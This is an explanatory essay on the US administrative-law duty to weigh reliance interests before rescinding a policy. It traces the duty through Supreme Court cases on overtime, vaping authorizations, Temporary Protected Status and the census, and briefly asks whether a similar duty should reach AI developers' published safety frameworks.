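# Reliance interests: the duty to weigh those who relied on a policy before withdrawing it, and whether it should reach AI developers' safety commitments

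## What reliance interests are and where the duty to weigh them comes from

In United States administrative law, a reliance interest is what a person stands to lose because they acted on the expectation that a government policy would continue. Lawyers call a federal agency's withdrawal of a rule, program or policy a rescission. When someone challenges a rescission in court, the judge may ask whether the agency considered the people who had arranged their affairs around the old policy.

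In 2006 the Department of Labor issued an opinion letter concluding that employers need not pay overtime to mortgage-loan officers, the staff who arrange home loans. Suppose that a small lender relied on the letter, hired more loan officers on fixed salaries and set its prices accordingly. In 2010 the department withdrew the letter without first asking for comments, and took the view that loan officers must have overtime after all. The Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over the withdrawal in 2015.

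The lender now has pay arrangements to renegotiate and a wage bill it did not budget for. That loss is its reliance interest. A rival that opened the day after the withdrawal might dislike the overtime rule just as much, but it would have no reliance interest, because it never planned around the letter. The department's duty is to notice that lenders relied on the letter, judge how much that matters and explain why it is going ahead anyway. It does not have to keep the letter, compensate the lender or persuade a judge that overtime for loan officers is good policy.

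### The demand for reasons

The duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which courts review the actions of federal agencies. The Act directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges have read those words to cover more than whims. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court tests whether the agency reasoned adequately, not whether it chose the best policy.

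Much of the test's modern content comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. Under President Reagan, they rescinded the requirement, reasoning that it would save few lives because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the rescission arbitrary because the regulators had not explained why they did not instead require airbags, which they had themselves declared effective.

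Bridgens's *Demystifying Reliance Interests in Judicial Review of Regulatory Change* identifies the principles from the case that still apply. A rescission must meet the same test as a new rule. The agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, and the court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. The Court also accepted that agencies do not make rules "to last forever". Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, went further and called a change of administration a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its programs.

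The majority did not give reliance as a reason for its decision, even though the insurers who opposed the rescission had already adopted premium discounts for cars with the safety equipment. Vester, in *Turning Square Corners*, a 2025 article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that the majority never invoked the insurers' expectations, although the legal scholar Cass Sunstein speculated at the time that a wish to protect reliance might best explain the decision.

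### From late fees to a general rule

The word "reliance" entered the test through the Supreme Court's decision in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996). A California credit card holder sued over late fees that were lawful in South Dakota, where the bank was located, but that she argued were unlawful in California. Federal law allows a national bank to charge out-of-state customers whatever "interest" its home state permits. While the case was under way, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, adopted a regulation defining interest to include late fees.

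The cardholder objected that the Comptroller's office had earlier taken a different view. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that inconsistency alone "is not fatal", but that a change which "does not take account of legitimate reliance on prior interpretation" may be arbitrary. The remark did not affect the outcome, because the Court found no change of official position. The cardholder could point only to an informal letter of 1964 and a deputy chief counsel's letter of 1988, which contradicted each other. The remark also came in a discussion of *Chevron*, the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but it had based the point about reliance on the wording of the APA, which has not changed.

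Scalia stated the point in general terms in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, enforces a ban on indecent language. Its officials had long held that a single passing expletive was not a violation, but in 2004 the commission announced that it could be. It then found two live awards shows from 2002 and 2003 indecent, though it imposed no penalty. A federal appeals court set the findings aside under its precedents, which required an agency that changed course to show why its original reasons no longer settled the matter and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one.

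The Supreme Court rejected that heavier burden by five votes to four, because the APA does not distinguish between an agency's first decision and a later one that undoes it. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position. The new policy must be lawful under the statute, there must be good reasons for it, and the agency must believe it is better, which a deliberate change ordinarily shows. The agency need not convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It must explain itself more fully in some cases, such as when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when the old policy "has engendered serious reliance interests that must be taken into account". Lawyers call these rules the change-in-position doctrine.

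The standard of review is the same when an agency changes a policy as when it adopts one, but a change sometimes requires more explanation because the agency has more facts to consider. These include the investments people made under the old rule. An agency that ignores important facts reasons badly whether it is making a policy or withdrawing one.

The overtime dispute also raised the question of whether reliance entitles people to an extra procedure. The Labor Department concluded in 1999 and 2001 that loan officers must get overtime pay, reversed itself in 2006, and reversed itself again in 2010. A trade association argued that an agency should have to publish a proposal and take comments before it abandons a settled reading of its own regulations, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., already required. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that requirement in *Perez v.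 Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015). Congress had exempted interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, from the comment procedure, and courts could not add a requirement that Congress had left out.

Justice Sotomayor's opinion pointed employers to other protections. One was the rule from *Fox Television*, which she restated in slightly stronger words, writing "more substantial justification" where Scalia had written "more detailed". Another was the safe harbor, a clause that Congress sometimes writes into a statute to protect people from liability if they followed an agency's earlier reading. The overtime statute has one. The Court was not asked to decide whether the department had weighed the lenders' reliance.

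Bridgens fairly criticizes the Court, as far as these three decisions go, for dealing with reliance "without a clear framework or guiding principles". The justices did not define a serious reliance interest in any of them, and the agency won all three. The Supreme Court first ruled against an agency expressly on reliance grounds in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), a dispute about overtime at car dealerships.

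### Who can rely

Scholars usually sort the people affected by a rescission into three classes, according to their relation to the policy. A regulated party, like the lender under the overtime rules, is directly bound by a rule and can face a penalty under it. A benefit recipient gets a payment, permit or status directly from an agency. A regulatory beneficiary gains indirectly from a rule or program aimed at others.

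The loan officers belong in the last class, since their overtime comes from a duty on their employers. The 2006 letter threatened their pay, and its withdrawal later upset the lenders' budgets, so reversing a policy twice can injure a different class each time. Vester gives another example, from 1983. For nearly fifty years the FCC had required radio stations to keep public logs of their programs, and citizens' groups used the logs as evidence when they opposed renewing a poor station's license. When the FCC dropped the requirement, the appeals court in Washington faulted the agency for failing to explain how the groups would get their information without some kind of log.

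Vester draws the boundary by looking at the relief a person could obtain, borrowing from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Corner Post*. If an agency fines a regulated party or denies a benefit recipient's application, either can contest the policy as it applies to their own case. A regulatory beneficiary never faces such an order and can only challenge the policy as a whole.

Courts have favored different groups at different times. In the 1970s and early 1980s, by Vester's account, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., worried that industry had too much influence over its regulators, and it protected regulatory beneficiaries with some zeal. In 1984 it held that energy regulators were wrong to weigh oil pipelines' reliance on an outdated formula for setting rates. Courts later became more sympathetic to regulated parties. The Supreme Court first required an agency to acknowledge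 regulatory beneficiaries' reliance in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), which concerned a program for immigrants who had arrived as children.

### Planning and warning

Judges and scholars have offered two reasons for the duty. The first is that people must be able to plan. In a 2014 brief in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that businesses need to know they can rely on the agency interpretations that shape their daily operations. Bridgens argues that a company often pays for cleaner machinery or safer premises years before anyone sees the gains, so a quick reversal can leave society with the costs and none of the benefits. The second reason is that the government should not punish people without warning, a principle rooted in due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

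Vester thinks the courts have confused these, and he traces the confusion to *Smiley*. There, Scalia cited two older cases in support of "legitimate reliance", and both concerned punishment. In one, the Court held that the government could not prosecute a company when its regulators' own rules had deprived it of fair warning that its conduct was criminal. In the other, the Court gave little weight to an industry's reliance on past labor rulings, partly because no one faced fines or new liability for past actions.

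The confusion matters because only people who can face a penalty need a warning. A judge who thinks of reliance in those terms will consider regulated parties and overlook everyone else, including regulatory beneficiaries, who also make plans. Vester adds that the law already deals with surprise penalties more directly, through the rule of fair notice and limits on retroactive regulation. The overtime case supports his point. A lender that had followed the 2006 letter in good faith could expect the safe harbor to protect it from claims for past overtime. It would still have had to rebuild its pay structure, and only the planning reason covers that loss.

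His criticism fits *Smiley* better than *Fox Television*. In the 2009 opinion, Scalia discussed serious reliance separately from punishment without notice, and he disposed of the latter by observing that the FCC had punished no one. Basing the duty on warning also has the practical advantage of keeping the number of possible claimants small. If the duty is based on planning, almost anyone affected by a policy, even indirectly, can assert an interest in it. Vester concedes that no agency could answer every such claim and leaves the limits to be worked out case by case.

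### Fair notice, estoppel and vested rights

Fair notice is one of three related ideas that would give a disappointed person something different from a duty to weigh reliance. It is a defense against a penalty. When the broadcasters' dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the justices ruled for Fox and ABC, with seven of them agreeing on a narrow due process ground in a short opinion (Elwood, Marwell and White 2012). The FCC had not told the networks before the broadcasts that material as brief as theirs could count as indecent. It therefore could not hold the old broadcasts against them, but it remained free to keep its stricter policy for the future.

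Estoppel prevents a person from going back on a representation that someone else has reasonably relied on to their detriment. It almost never succeeds against the federal government. In 1947 the Supreme Court refused to make the federal crop insurer pay an Idaho farmer whose wheat failed, although the insurer's local agents had assured him that the crop qualified. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Court said it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. A successful estoppel claim would bind an agency to its representation, whereas the APA requires the agency only to consider people's reliance on it.

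No one in the United States has a vested right to a policy, meaning a settled entitlement to its continuation, although a contract, a statute or the Constitution may protect a particular payment or piece of property. A federal appeals court wrote in 1971, in a passage that Vester quotes, that new rules "may abolish or modify pre-existing interests". So even if a person with a strong reliance interest wins in court, the agency can still withdraw the policy if it reconsiders and gives better reasons.

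### Why the question arises for AI developers

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Governments, customers, employees and the public can plan around it, as lenders planned around the Labor Department's letter. The developer can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The APA binds only federal agencies, so it does not require developers to weigh others' reliance before making such changes.

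## Deciding whether the duty applies

A federal agency can upset people's plans without having to consider their reliance. Before a judge asks whether the agency considered it, the challengers' case must meet four conditions: a court can review the decision, the agency had a settled position, the agency changed that position, and the challengers relied on the position itself rather than on a hunch about what officials would do. Failing any one of these usually defeats the reliance claim, however much the change has harmed the challengers.

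### Whether a court can review the decision

Judges presume that Congress wants them to be able to review what agencies do. Justice Kagan gave the two general exceptions in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Mullin v. Doe* (2026). A court cannot hear an APA claim if another statute precludes review, or if the law commits the action to the agency's discretion, which roughly means that judges have no standard to measure it against. The government relied on the discretion exception to defend ending the program for immigrants who had arrived as children, and lost on that point in 2020.

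Humanitarian relief for foreigners has come under both exceptions in turn. From 1960 the government sometimes let people stay when their home countries had become unsafe, although no statute specified when it should. In a 1988 case about a refusal of this relief, a federal appeals judge wrote that the court had "no meaningful standard" for judging the decision. Congress replaced the practice in 1990 with Temporary Protected Status (TPS). The Secretary of Homeland Security may designate a country because of war, natural disaster or other extraordinary conditions, which allows certain of its nationals already in the United States to work and protects them from deportation. At least every 18 months, the Secretary must consult other agencies, review the designation and end it if the conditions no longer hold.

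So Congress supplied the missing standards, but in the same statute it wrote that there is "no judicial review of any determination" by the Secretary about designating a country or ending a designation.

Haiti was designated in 2010 after an earthquake, and Syria in 2012 during the Assad government's attacks on civilians. In the autumn of 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem gave notice that she was ending both designations. Seven Syrians and five Haitians sued. One of their complaints was that she had hardly consulted anyone. An aide had emailed the State Department about each country, and an official had replied that the department had "no foreign policy concerns", which did not address whether people could safely return. Federal judges in New York and Washington postponed the terminations, and both thought the plaintiffs' APA claims were likely to succeed.

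The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts on June 25, 2026, by six votes to three. Justice Alito reasoned that the bar on judicial review covers the consultation under either meaning of "determination." If the word means the process of reaching a decision, the consultation is part of that process. If it means only the final decision, the consultation is still a matter "with respect to" that decision.

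Kagan answered that the second argument rearranges the statute's words. Congress wrote of determinations with respect to a termination, not of earlier steps with respect to a determination. She would have let judges check whether the Secretary had consulted, but not whether the Secretary's conclusion about Haiti was right. Her grammatical point is good, but Alito's first reading does not depend on the phrase she disputed.

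A reliance claim would probably have failed even on Kagan's reading. The statute requires consultation as a separate step before the decision, whereas a complaint that the Secretary gave too little thought to people's reliance challenges her reasoning for the decision. The statute also requires her to end a designation once the conditions for it no longer hold, so she has little discretion to keep it on the ground that people have settled.

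Neither Alito nor Kagan discussed "reliance interests" by name, but the dissent describes them. Fritz Emmanuel Lesly Miot has held TPS for fifteen years and works in a California laboratory that studies Alzheimer's disease. He has Type 1 diabetes, which can be fatal in Haiti because the health system has collapsed. Another plaintiff, suing as Laila Doe, fled Syria in 2013 with her daughter, who is now 17 and speaks little Arabic. She works in Illinois with people who have disabilities and looks after her mother, a US citizen. Kagan wrote that hundreds of thousands of Haitians and Syrians would lose their legal status and work permits. They have far more at stake than a lender with a payroll to renegotiate, yet they cannot argue in court that the Secretary ignored what they stand to lose.

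Recipients keep, at most, a constitutional claim. The Court did not decide whether the bar on judicial review extends to constitutional claims, though Justice Thomas would have held that it does. It found that the Haitians were unlikely to prove that race had motivated the termination. Alito argued that Congress could step in if a Secretary abused this unreviewable power, for instance through its control of spending. That is not much help to a recipient whose status can end 60 days after a notice appears.

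### The vaping applications

Most withdrawn policies have no such statute behind them, so the next question is what the agency's position was. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025).

Under a 2009 statute, a company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product. The company has to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the FDA must weigh the smokers who might quit against the non-smokers who might start. In 2016 the agency ruled that e-cigarettes were tobacco products. That made most of those on the market illegal, so the FDA delayed enforcement to give manufacturers time to apply. After several changes, a federal court set the deadline at September 9, 2020.

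Meanwhile, officials used presentations, a proposed rule and long guidance documents to try to explain what a good application would contain. They discussed the scientific evidence a company might submit and the products it should compare its own with, and they said which illegally sold devices they would act against first. They also urged companies to include marketing plans showing how they would keep vapes away from children, and in the proposed rule they called the information in these plans "critical".

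Two small manufacturers, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, applied on the last day. They made flavored liquids for refillable devices, with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry" and "Iced Blackberry Lemonade". They had pooled money with similar companies to pay for a review of the scientific literature, and Vapetasia added a customer survey. More than 500 companies submitted applications, covering over 6.5 million products.

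In July 2021, as applications piled up, FDA staff wrote an internal memorandum that treated the lack of a randomized trial or a long-running cohort study as a "fatal flaw". A second memorandum, in August, allowed for other robust evidence, but the agency withdrew it eight days later. The FDA then began denying applications, with a first wave that covered 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products. It told Triton and Vapetasia that they had not shown, by a trial, a cohort study or other reliable evidence, that their flavors did more for adult smokers than tobacco-flavored vapes did. "For the sake of efficiency", the agency had not evaluated their marketing plans.

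The companies took the denials to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A three-judge panel ruled against them, but the full court reheard the case. In *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), the majority found that the FDA had pulled a "surprise switch" on the applicants and then blamed them for relying on its guidance. Other appeals courts had sided with the agency, so the Supreme Court took the case.

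Alito, writing for a unanimous Court on April 2, 2025, reduced the change-in-position doctrine to two questions. First, did the agency change an existing policy? Second, if it did, did it show that it knew it was changing course, and give good reasons? The duty to consider serious reliance belongs to the second question, so a judge who finds no change does not need to consider reliance. That is largely how Triton and Vapetasia lost.

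### Whether the agency had committed itself

The companies' best evidence of a change was a 2018 slide on which the FDA said "no specific studies" would be required. Alito read it alongside everything else officials had told applicants. At the same meeting, an official had said that some new testing was likely in most situations. In its 2019 guidance, the FDA allowed companies to cite literature reviews but called them "a less robust form of support". He concluded that the FDA had told companies they could do without a trial if they had other rigorous evidence, and had then denied their applications because their other evidence was weak.

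The applications made that conclusion easier to reach. The companies' own literature review had found too little evidence to say whether flavors help people quit smoking. In Vapetasia's survey, 83 percent of respondents credited e-cigarettes with helping them quit, but the FDA found that the survey was not adequately tied to the flavored products Vapetasia wanted to sell.

The "fatal flaw" memorandum was more awkward for the agency because it was much stricter than anything the public had heard. The FDA told the Court that the memorandum had played no part in the decisions. Judges presume that officials are telling the truth unless challengers make a strong showing of bad faith, which the companies had not done.

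The FDA had been even vaguer about comparisons. It had never explicitly told applicants to test fruit and dessert flavors against tobacco flavor, and its 2019 guidance had left them some choice. But officials had recommended comparisons between products and had often warned that sweet flavors attracted young people. Alito called the later requirement a "predictable outgrowth" of that advice. He also pointed out that the companies had repeatedly tried to make this comparison in their applications, so they had evidently understood.

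The argument about devices rested on 2020 guidance in which the FDA put flavored cartridges, which Triton and Vapetasia did not make, at the top of its enforcement list. But the list also included any product whose marketing was likely to appeal to minors, and the FDA had not promised to leave refillable devices alone. Alito contrasted this with *Fox Television*, where broadcasters had a real safe harbor.

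The Court was therefore asking what the agency had committed itself to, rather than what a reasonable applicant had come to expect. Alito conceded that companies "may have come away with the impression" that the FDA would ask for less proof. The Comptroller's letters in *Smiley* had also fallen short of a commitment.

An obvious objection is that this rewards vagueness, since an agency that writes clearly must explain itself when it changes its mind, while one that hedges every sentence may not have to. Alito himself described the FDA as "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what applicants had to provide. Justice Sotomayor joined his opinion but rejected that description, because she thought the agency had reasonably left companies some flexibility about a product that was dangerous to children. Her explanation is plausible for a new field where nobody yet knew what good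 evidence looked like, but it would be less convincing for an agency that had regulated the same industry for thirty years.

### Guidance that binds no one

In a footnote, Alito left open whether the change-in-position doctrine applies when an agency abandons nonbinding guidance like the FDA's, which neither the agency nor the companies had to follow. Both sides had assumed that it does, and the Court assumed so too, "without deciding". The Court had traditionally applied the doctrine to positions that agencies had set out more formally. The exception was the 2020 case about immigrants who arrived as children. The government had announced that program in a policy statement, but officials had also set up a standard process for reviewing applications, which the Court thought was close to deciding individual cases.

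If the doctrine does not extend to guidance, an agency could drop even a clear and specific document without mentioning the people who had followed it. There is a reasonable case for allowing this. Agencies issue guidance because it leaves them free to change course, and the FDA had no obligation to issue any. If it had to defend every departure from its advice in court, it might give less advice.

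Alito's own account of the doctrine supports the other side. He said it exists because "an agency should not mislead regulated entities", and people plan around guidance whatever its legal status, often because it is the only information they have. *Perez* also supports this side, because the Court there offered employers the protection of *Fox Television* even though interpretive rules do not have the force of law. Alito's footnote does not mention *Perez*. Until the Court settles the matter, a challenger can argue that guidance counts, and an agency that wants to be safe should act as if it does.

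### The marketing plans

The FDA had plainly changed its position on marketing plans. It had called the information in them critical and then not looked at it. The Fifth Circuit held that this was arbitrary, and the FDA did not contest that finding in the Supreme Court. It argued instead that the error was harmless, because it had since read very similar plans from other manufacturers and turned those companies down too.

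The Fifth Circuit had rejected that argument, reasoning that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result anyway. The Supreme Court thought this too strict, because a court need not send a case back when the mistake clearly made no difference to the procedure or the outcome. But it also suspected that the FDA's test was too lenient, since a court normally returns a flawed decision to the agency even if it thinks the agency will probably decide the same way again. The justices left the final answer to the Fifth Circuit, vacating its judgment and telling it to reconsider the issue of the marketing plans.

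It is less clear what happened to Triton and Vapetasia after that. The latest report on Law360's running page for their case, *Wages and White Lion Invest v. FDA* (2021), is from June 2026 and concerns a different question. Judges were pressing the FDA on whether its nearly uniform denials amounted to a regulation it had never put out for public comment.

The Fifth Circuit answered that question on August 19 in a case brought by other companies, *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The judges accepted that the Supreme Court's ruling had ruled out the argument about a change of position. They still vacated the denials because, in their view, the FDA had turned its demand for a comparison with tobacco flavor into a binding rule without first inviting comments, which the APA required. The Supreme Court had expressly declined to consider that point. A company can win on this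 ground without having relied on anything, and the FDA may be able to adopt the same standard again if it follows the procedure.

The complaint about marketing plans also changed the FDA's practice. Judge Wilson (2026), in *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, recounts that the agency now reviews every applicant's plan because several courts had objected. The FDA reviewed VDX's plan, found nothing new in it, and denied the application. It explained that age checks at the till do little when teenagers mostly get vapes from friends or relatives, or steal them. The only measures it had found good enough were locks on the device itself, such as a fingerprint reader. Wilson and his colleagues upheld the denial.

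### Reliance or a guess

In discussing devices, Alito added that even if the FDA had changed its enforcement priorities, the companies could not say that the change had upset a serious reliance interest. At most, he wrote, the 2020 guidance might have led them to think that the FDA would treat refillable devices more favorably than cartridges. A belief about how an agency is likely to use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

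His second reason was that earlier cases had set a much higher bar. In *Encino Motorcars* an industry had relied on a policy for decades, whereas Triton and Vapetasia were in the first wave of decisions under a new power. The first reason, about the kind of expectation a person had, can rule out a claim at the start. How long they had held that expectation is better treated as affecting the claim's weight. Decades cannot be the minimum, since the program for immigrants who arrived as children was only five years old when the government moved to end it.

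It will be hard to tell a policy from a guess when an agency publishes its enforcement plans. In 2026 the FDA adopted a policy that lets some vapes onto the market without the full review, and pediatricians, parents and health groups sued to stop it, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reported in October that the maker of Naked 100 had asked to join the case to defend the policy, telling the court that reversing it could push the company's products off the shelves.

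If the FDA withdrew the policy itself, Naked 100's maker would have a stronger claim than Triton had, because it could point to a published decision to allow sales, while Triton had only inferred leniency from a list of priorities. The FDA could reply that a decision not to enforce the law is always provisional, and that the company knew its products lacked authorization. The 2025 ruling does not settle which would be right. Much would depend on whether the FDA had promised to leave such products alone or had only put them lower on its list.

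### A sequence for any withdrawn policy

An official or a challenger can work through the questions in this order:

1. Read the statute behind the policy. If Congress has barred review, or has given judges no standard to apply, an APA claim about reliance will fail and the argument has to go to the agency or to Congress. A constitutional claim may survive.
2. Find the sentence in which the agency took its position. If that sentence is hedged, and the documents around it are too, there is probably no commitment to change. If it is clear but appears in nonbinding guidance, carry on, bearing in mind that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the doctrine extends that far.
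3. Set the sentence beside what the agency did later. Repealing a rule or dropping a long-standing practice is a change. Asking for something that a careful reader could have predicted is not.
4. Ask what people were counting on when they spent their money or made their plans. It has to be the policy, and a forecast of how strictly officials would enforce the law is not enough.
5. If the claim is still standing, the agency must find out who relied on the policy, judge how serious their reliance is and weigh it against the reasons for the change. It may then withdraw the policy all the same.

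## Finding out who relied and what proof is needed

The three tasks in the last step of that sequence can together be called a reliance assessment. The first is finding out who relied on the old policy. Courts have not fully settled how much the people affected must tell the agency and how much officials must work out for themselves. The main authority is a case about overtime at car dealerships.

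### The service advisors

At a car dealership, a service advisor listens to customers' complaints about their cars, suggests repairs and writes up the orders. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay most workers at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 a week. In 1961 Congress exempted everyone who worked at a car dealership. Five years later it narrowed the exemption to "any salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing" vehicles. A partsman fetches parts for the mechanics. Service advisors don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because they sell repairs but don't sell or repair cars.

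The Department of Labor ruled in 1970 that service advisors were not exempt. The Fifth Circuit rejected that reading in 1973, other courts followed, and in 1978 the department accepted the courts' view in an opinion letter. In 1987 it put the same view in the handbook for its field staff, adding that it would revise the 1970 regulation "as soon as is practicable". It proposed the revision twenty-one years later, in 2008, observing that every court to consider the question had found service advisors exempt. But in 2011 the department issued a final rule that returned to its 1970 position.

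The dealers had been relying on a letter and a staff manual that contradicted the old regulation, which had stayed on the books throughout. Vester cites the letter as proof that an informal position can create weighty reliance if it lasts long enough. This supports the argument that the duty extends to guidance, a question the Supreme Court has since left open.

Five current and former service advisors at a Mercedes-Benz dealership in the Los Angeles area sued for overtime. They said they worked eleven-hour shifts at least five days a week and earned only commission. The trial court dismissed the claim, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it, deferring to the 2011 rule under *Chevron*.

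In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that judgment by six votes to two. Justice Kennedy wrote that dealers and service advisors had negotiated their pay since 1978 on the understanding that the exemption applied. The new rule could force "systemic, significant changes" to their pay arrangements and expose dealers to substantial claims. He wrote that a brief explanation might be enough in other circumstances, but not after decades of reliance.

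The department acknowledged its practice since 1978, recorded a comment from the dealers' trade association that the industry had relied on it, and said that it had "carefully considered" all the comments. It stated that the statute "does not include such positions" and that it believed its own reading to be reasonable, without explaining why Congress would exempt people who sell cars but not people who sell repairs. An agency can therefore identify exactly who relied on a policy and still lose in court if it doesn't explain why the change is worth the disruption.

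Kennedy concluded that the rule could not carry the force of law and that courts owed it no deference. He did not decide whether service advisors were entitled to overtime, though Vester's article says he held them exempt. He sent that question back to the Ninth Circuit, which again sided with the workers. The dealers won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2018), by five votes to four. Justice Thomas reasoned that a salesman is someone who sells goods or services, and that "servicing" must include work that supports repairs, since partsmen, like service advisors, do not spend most of their time repairing cars.

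Because the dealers had relied on the exemption, the first decision gave them a hearing in which the 2011 rule carried no weight. The second decision kept the exemption because a majority read the statute in the dealers' favor. If one more justice had read it as the Ninth Circuit did, the dealers would have lost the exemption despite thirty-three years of reliance.

### How much a comment must say

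Kennedy had little evidence of reliance. He cited one comment, which the National Automobile Dealers Association filed in September 2008. For the effect on pay, he cited a brief that the association and others filed in the Supreme Court, long after the department made its decision. He quoted no contracts and gave no figures. He did not ask whether the Los Angeles dealership had based its own pay plan on the 1978 letter, since he was concerned with the industry as a whole.

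Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed in a concurrence to the U.S. Supreme Court's 2016 opinion that the department had explained itself badly. But she warned against making too much of the case. She wrote that reliance "does not overwhelm good reasons for a policy change" and that the department could still decide that overtime pay was worth the cost to dealers.

She wrote in a footnote that how fully an agency must discuss reliance depends on how thoroughly public comments address it. The department had received "only conclusory references" to reliance, so she thought it could not be blamed for failing to discuss the issue at length. She also doubted that the dealers' loss was as large as they said, since the overtime statute's safe harbor could shield them from claims for past overtime. A separate exemption covered retail and service workers who earn at least half their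 pay on commission and whose regular rate is more than one and a half times the minimum wage; many service advisors were paid on commission.

Kennedy and Ginsburg can both be right, because they were looking at different facts. The department could know without any comments that an industry would set its pay according to an exemption in place since 1978, but it needed comments to learn how many service advisors fell outside the commission exemption or what new contracts would cost. Officials can infer from a policy's age and reach that people have probably relied on it, though only those people can show how much they stand to lose. Vester thinks Kennedy went further and returned to the practice of the 1970s, when judges expected agencies to notice obvious problems unprompted.

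Ginsburg was a little hard on the association. In 2008 the department was proposing to write the exemption into its regulations. The plan suited the dealers, so they had little reason to document what losing the exemption would cost. The department then reversed itself at the end of the same proceeding. People who favor a policy would do well to describe their reliance on it in detail, even when the agency proposes to keep it.

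### Speaking up before the decision

People who wait until a lawsuit to raise their reliance may be too late. In *Mingo Logan Coal Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, another 2016 case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had withdrawn a coal company's permission to discharge dredged material at certain sites. The company told the appeals court that it had spent millions of dollars preparing and starting work there. The EPA conceded that it had not considered this spending, but argued that the company had never clearly raised the point with the agency or the trial court.

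The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the EPA. It held that parties must present such arguments "forcefully" to the agency, and that the EPA had never had the chance to weigh the company's costs against the environmental case for acting. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He argued that reversing a decision costs more than making a fresh one whenever people have invested in the meantime, and that the agency must justify the extra cost. He wrote that the EPA had considered the benefits to animals but "never considered the costs to humans".

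Kavanaugh had a point, because an official who revokes a mine's permit can safely assume that someone has spent money on the mine. But the company knew how much it had spent, and the majority's rule gives companies a reason to disclose such figures while the agency can still use them.

Agencies must deal with obvious aspects of a problem even if no commenter raised them, and reliance will often be obvious when a reversal wipes out large investments. When an agency withdraws a policy by memorandum without inviting comments, the people affected have no formal opportunity to speak, and officials must look for reliance themselves. The Supreme Court held this in 2020 in the case about immigrants who had arrived as children.

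### The users of the census

The dealers were regulated parties, and a single brief comment was enough for their reliance to be taken seriously. States, cities and companies had much better evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), but the Supreme Court did not discuss their reliance.

The Department of Commerce had long left a citizenship question off the main census form, fearing it would discourage people from responding. Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add it to the 2020 form, saying the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. States and cities sued. The trial judge found that states had relied on census data for "countless sovereign purposes", and that some were legally required to use it, a few by their own constitutions. Local governments told the Supreme Court that an undercount would cut federal money for schools and public services.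 Nielsen, an analytics firm, said its projections, and the clients who bought them, depended on an accurate count. Vester describes Nielsen's claim as backed by substantial capital investment and a network of contracts.

Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the states might lose federal funds, but he used this only to show that they could sue. When he reviewed whether Ross's reasoning was adequate, he did not ask whether Ross should have considered anyone's reliance. He and four other justices thought the decision would have been lawful if Ross's explanation had been honest. The Court sent it back only because it found the explanation was a pretext, and the administration then dropped the question.

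Vester sees a double standard. The states, the cities and Nielsen were regulatory beneficiaries, because the duty to answer the census falls on residents, who can be fined up to $100 for refusing, and everyone who uses the results gains indirectly. He argues that their interests were as concrete as a car dealer's, and that Ross might have chosen differently if he had had to address them. Ross noted in his memorandum that the Census Bureau could match 88.6 percent of the population to credible government records, which offered another way to get citizenship data.

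The comparison with the dealers is not quite fair, though, because a dealer who had expected to owe overtime would have written a different pay plan. A state whose constitution ties its electoral districts to the census will use the census whatever is on the form, so it depends on the count without having made a choice because of the policy. Nielsen is a better example because it chose to build a business on census figures, and the department had left the question off to keep those figures accurate. Even then, Nielsen would have had to show that it was counting on that policy and not just on the Bureau's general competence. The Court considered none of this, so its silence is not a ruling that indirect beneficiaries can never rely.

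### Whose reliance should count

Vester, Haiyun Damon-Feng and Landyn Wm. Rookard have offered three answers to the question that the Court passed over.

Vester would count indirect beneficiaries because they also plan around policies, and because officials otherwise have little reason to consider them. Regulated companies often hold information that an agency needs, can keep proposals off its agenda, and help shape rules before the public sees a draft. Beneficiaries usually have to sue after the fact. If only companies can win a reliance case, officials who want to avoid losing in court will study the harm to companies and neglect the harm to everyone else.

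Vester finds four limits in the decisions since 2020 that would keep the number of claims manageable. The beneficiaries' reliance must be concrete, meaning that money or property is at stake. It must also be widely shared, substantial, and foreseeable to the agency when it changed its policy. Census users have a good claim by these standards, especially since federal law requires the Census Bureau to consult the states and send them data for redistricting.

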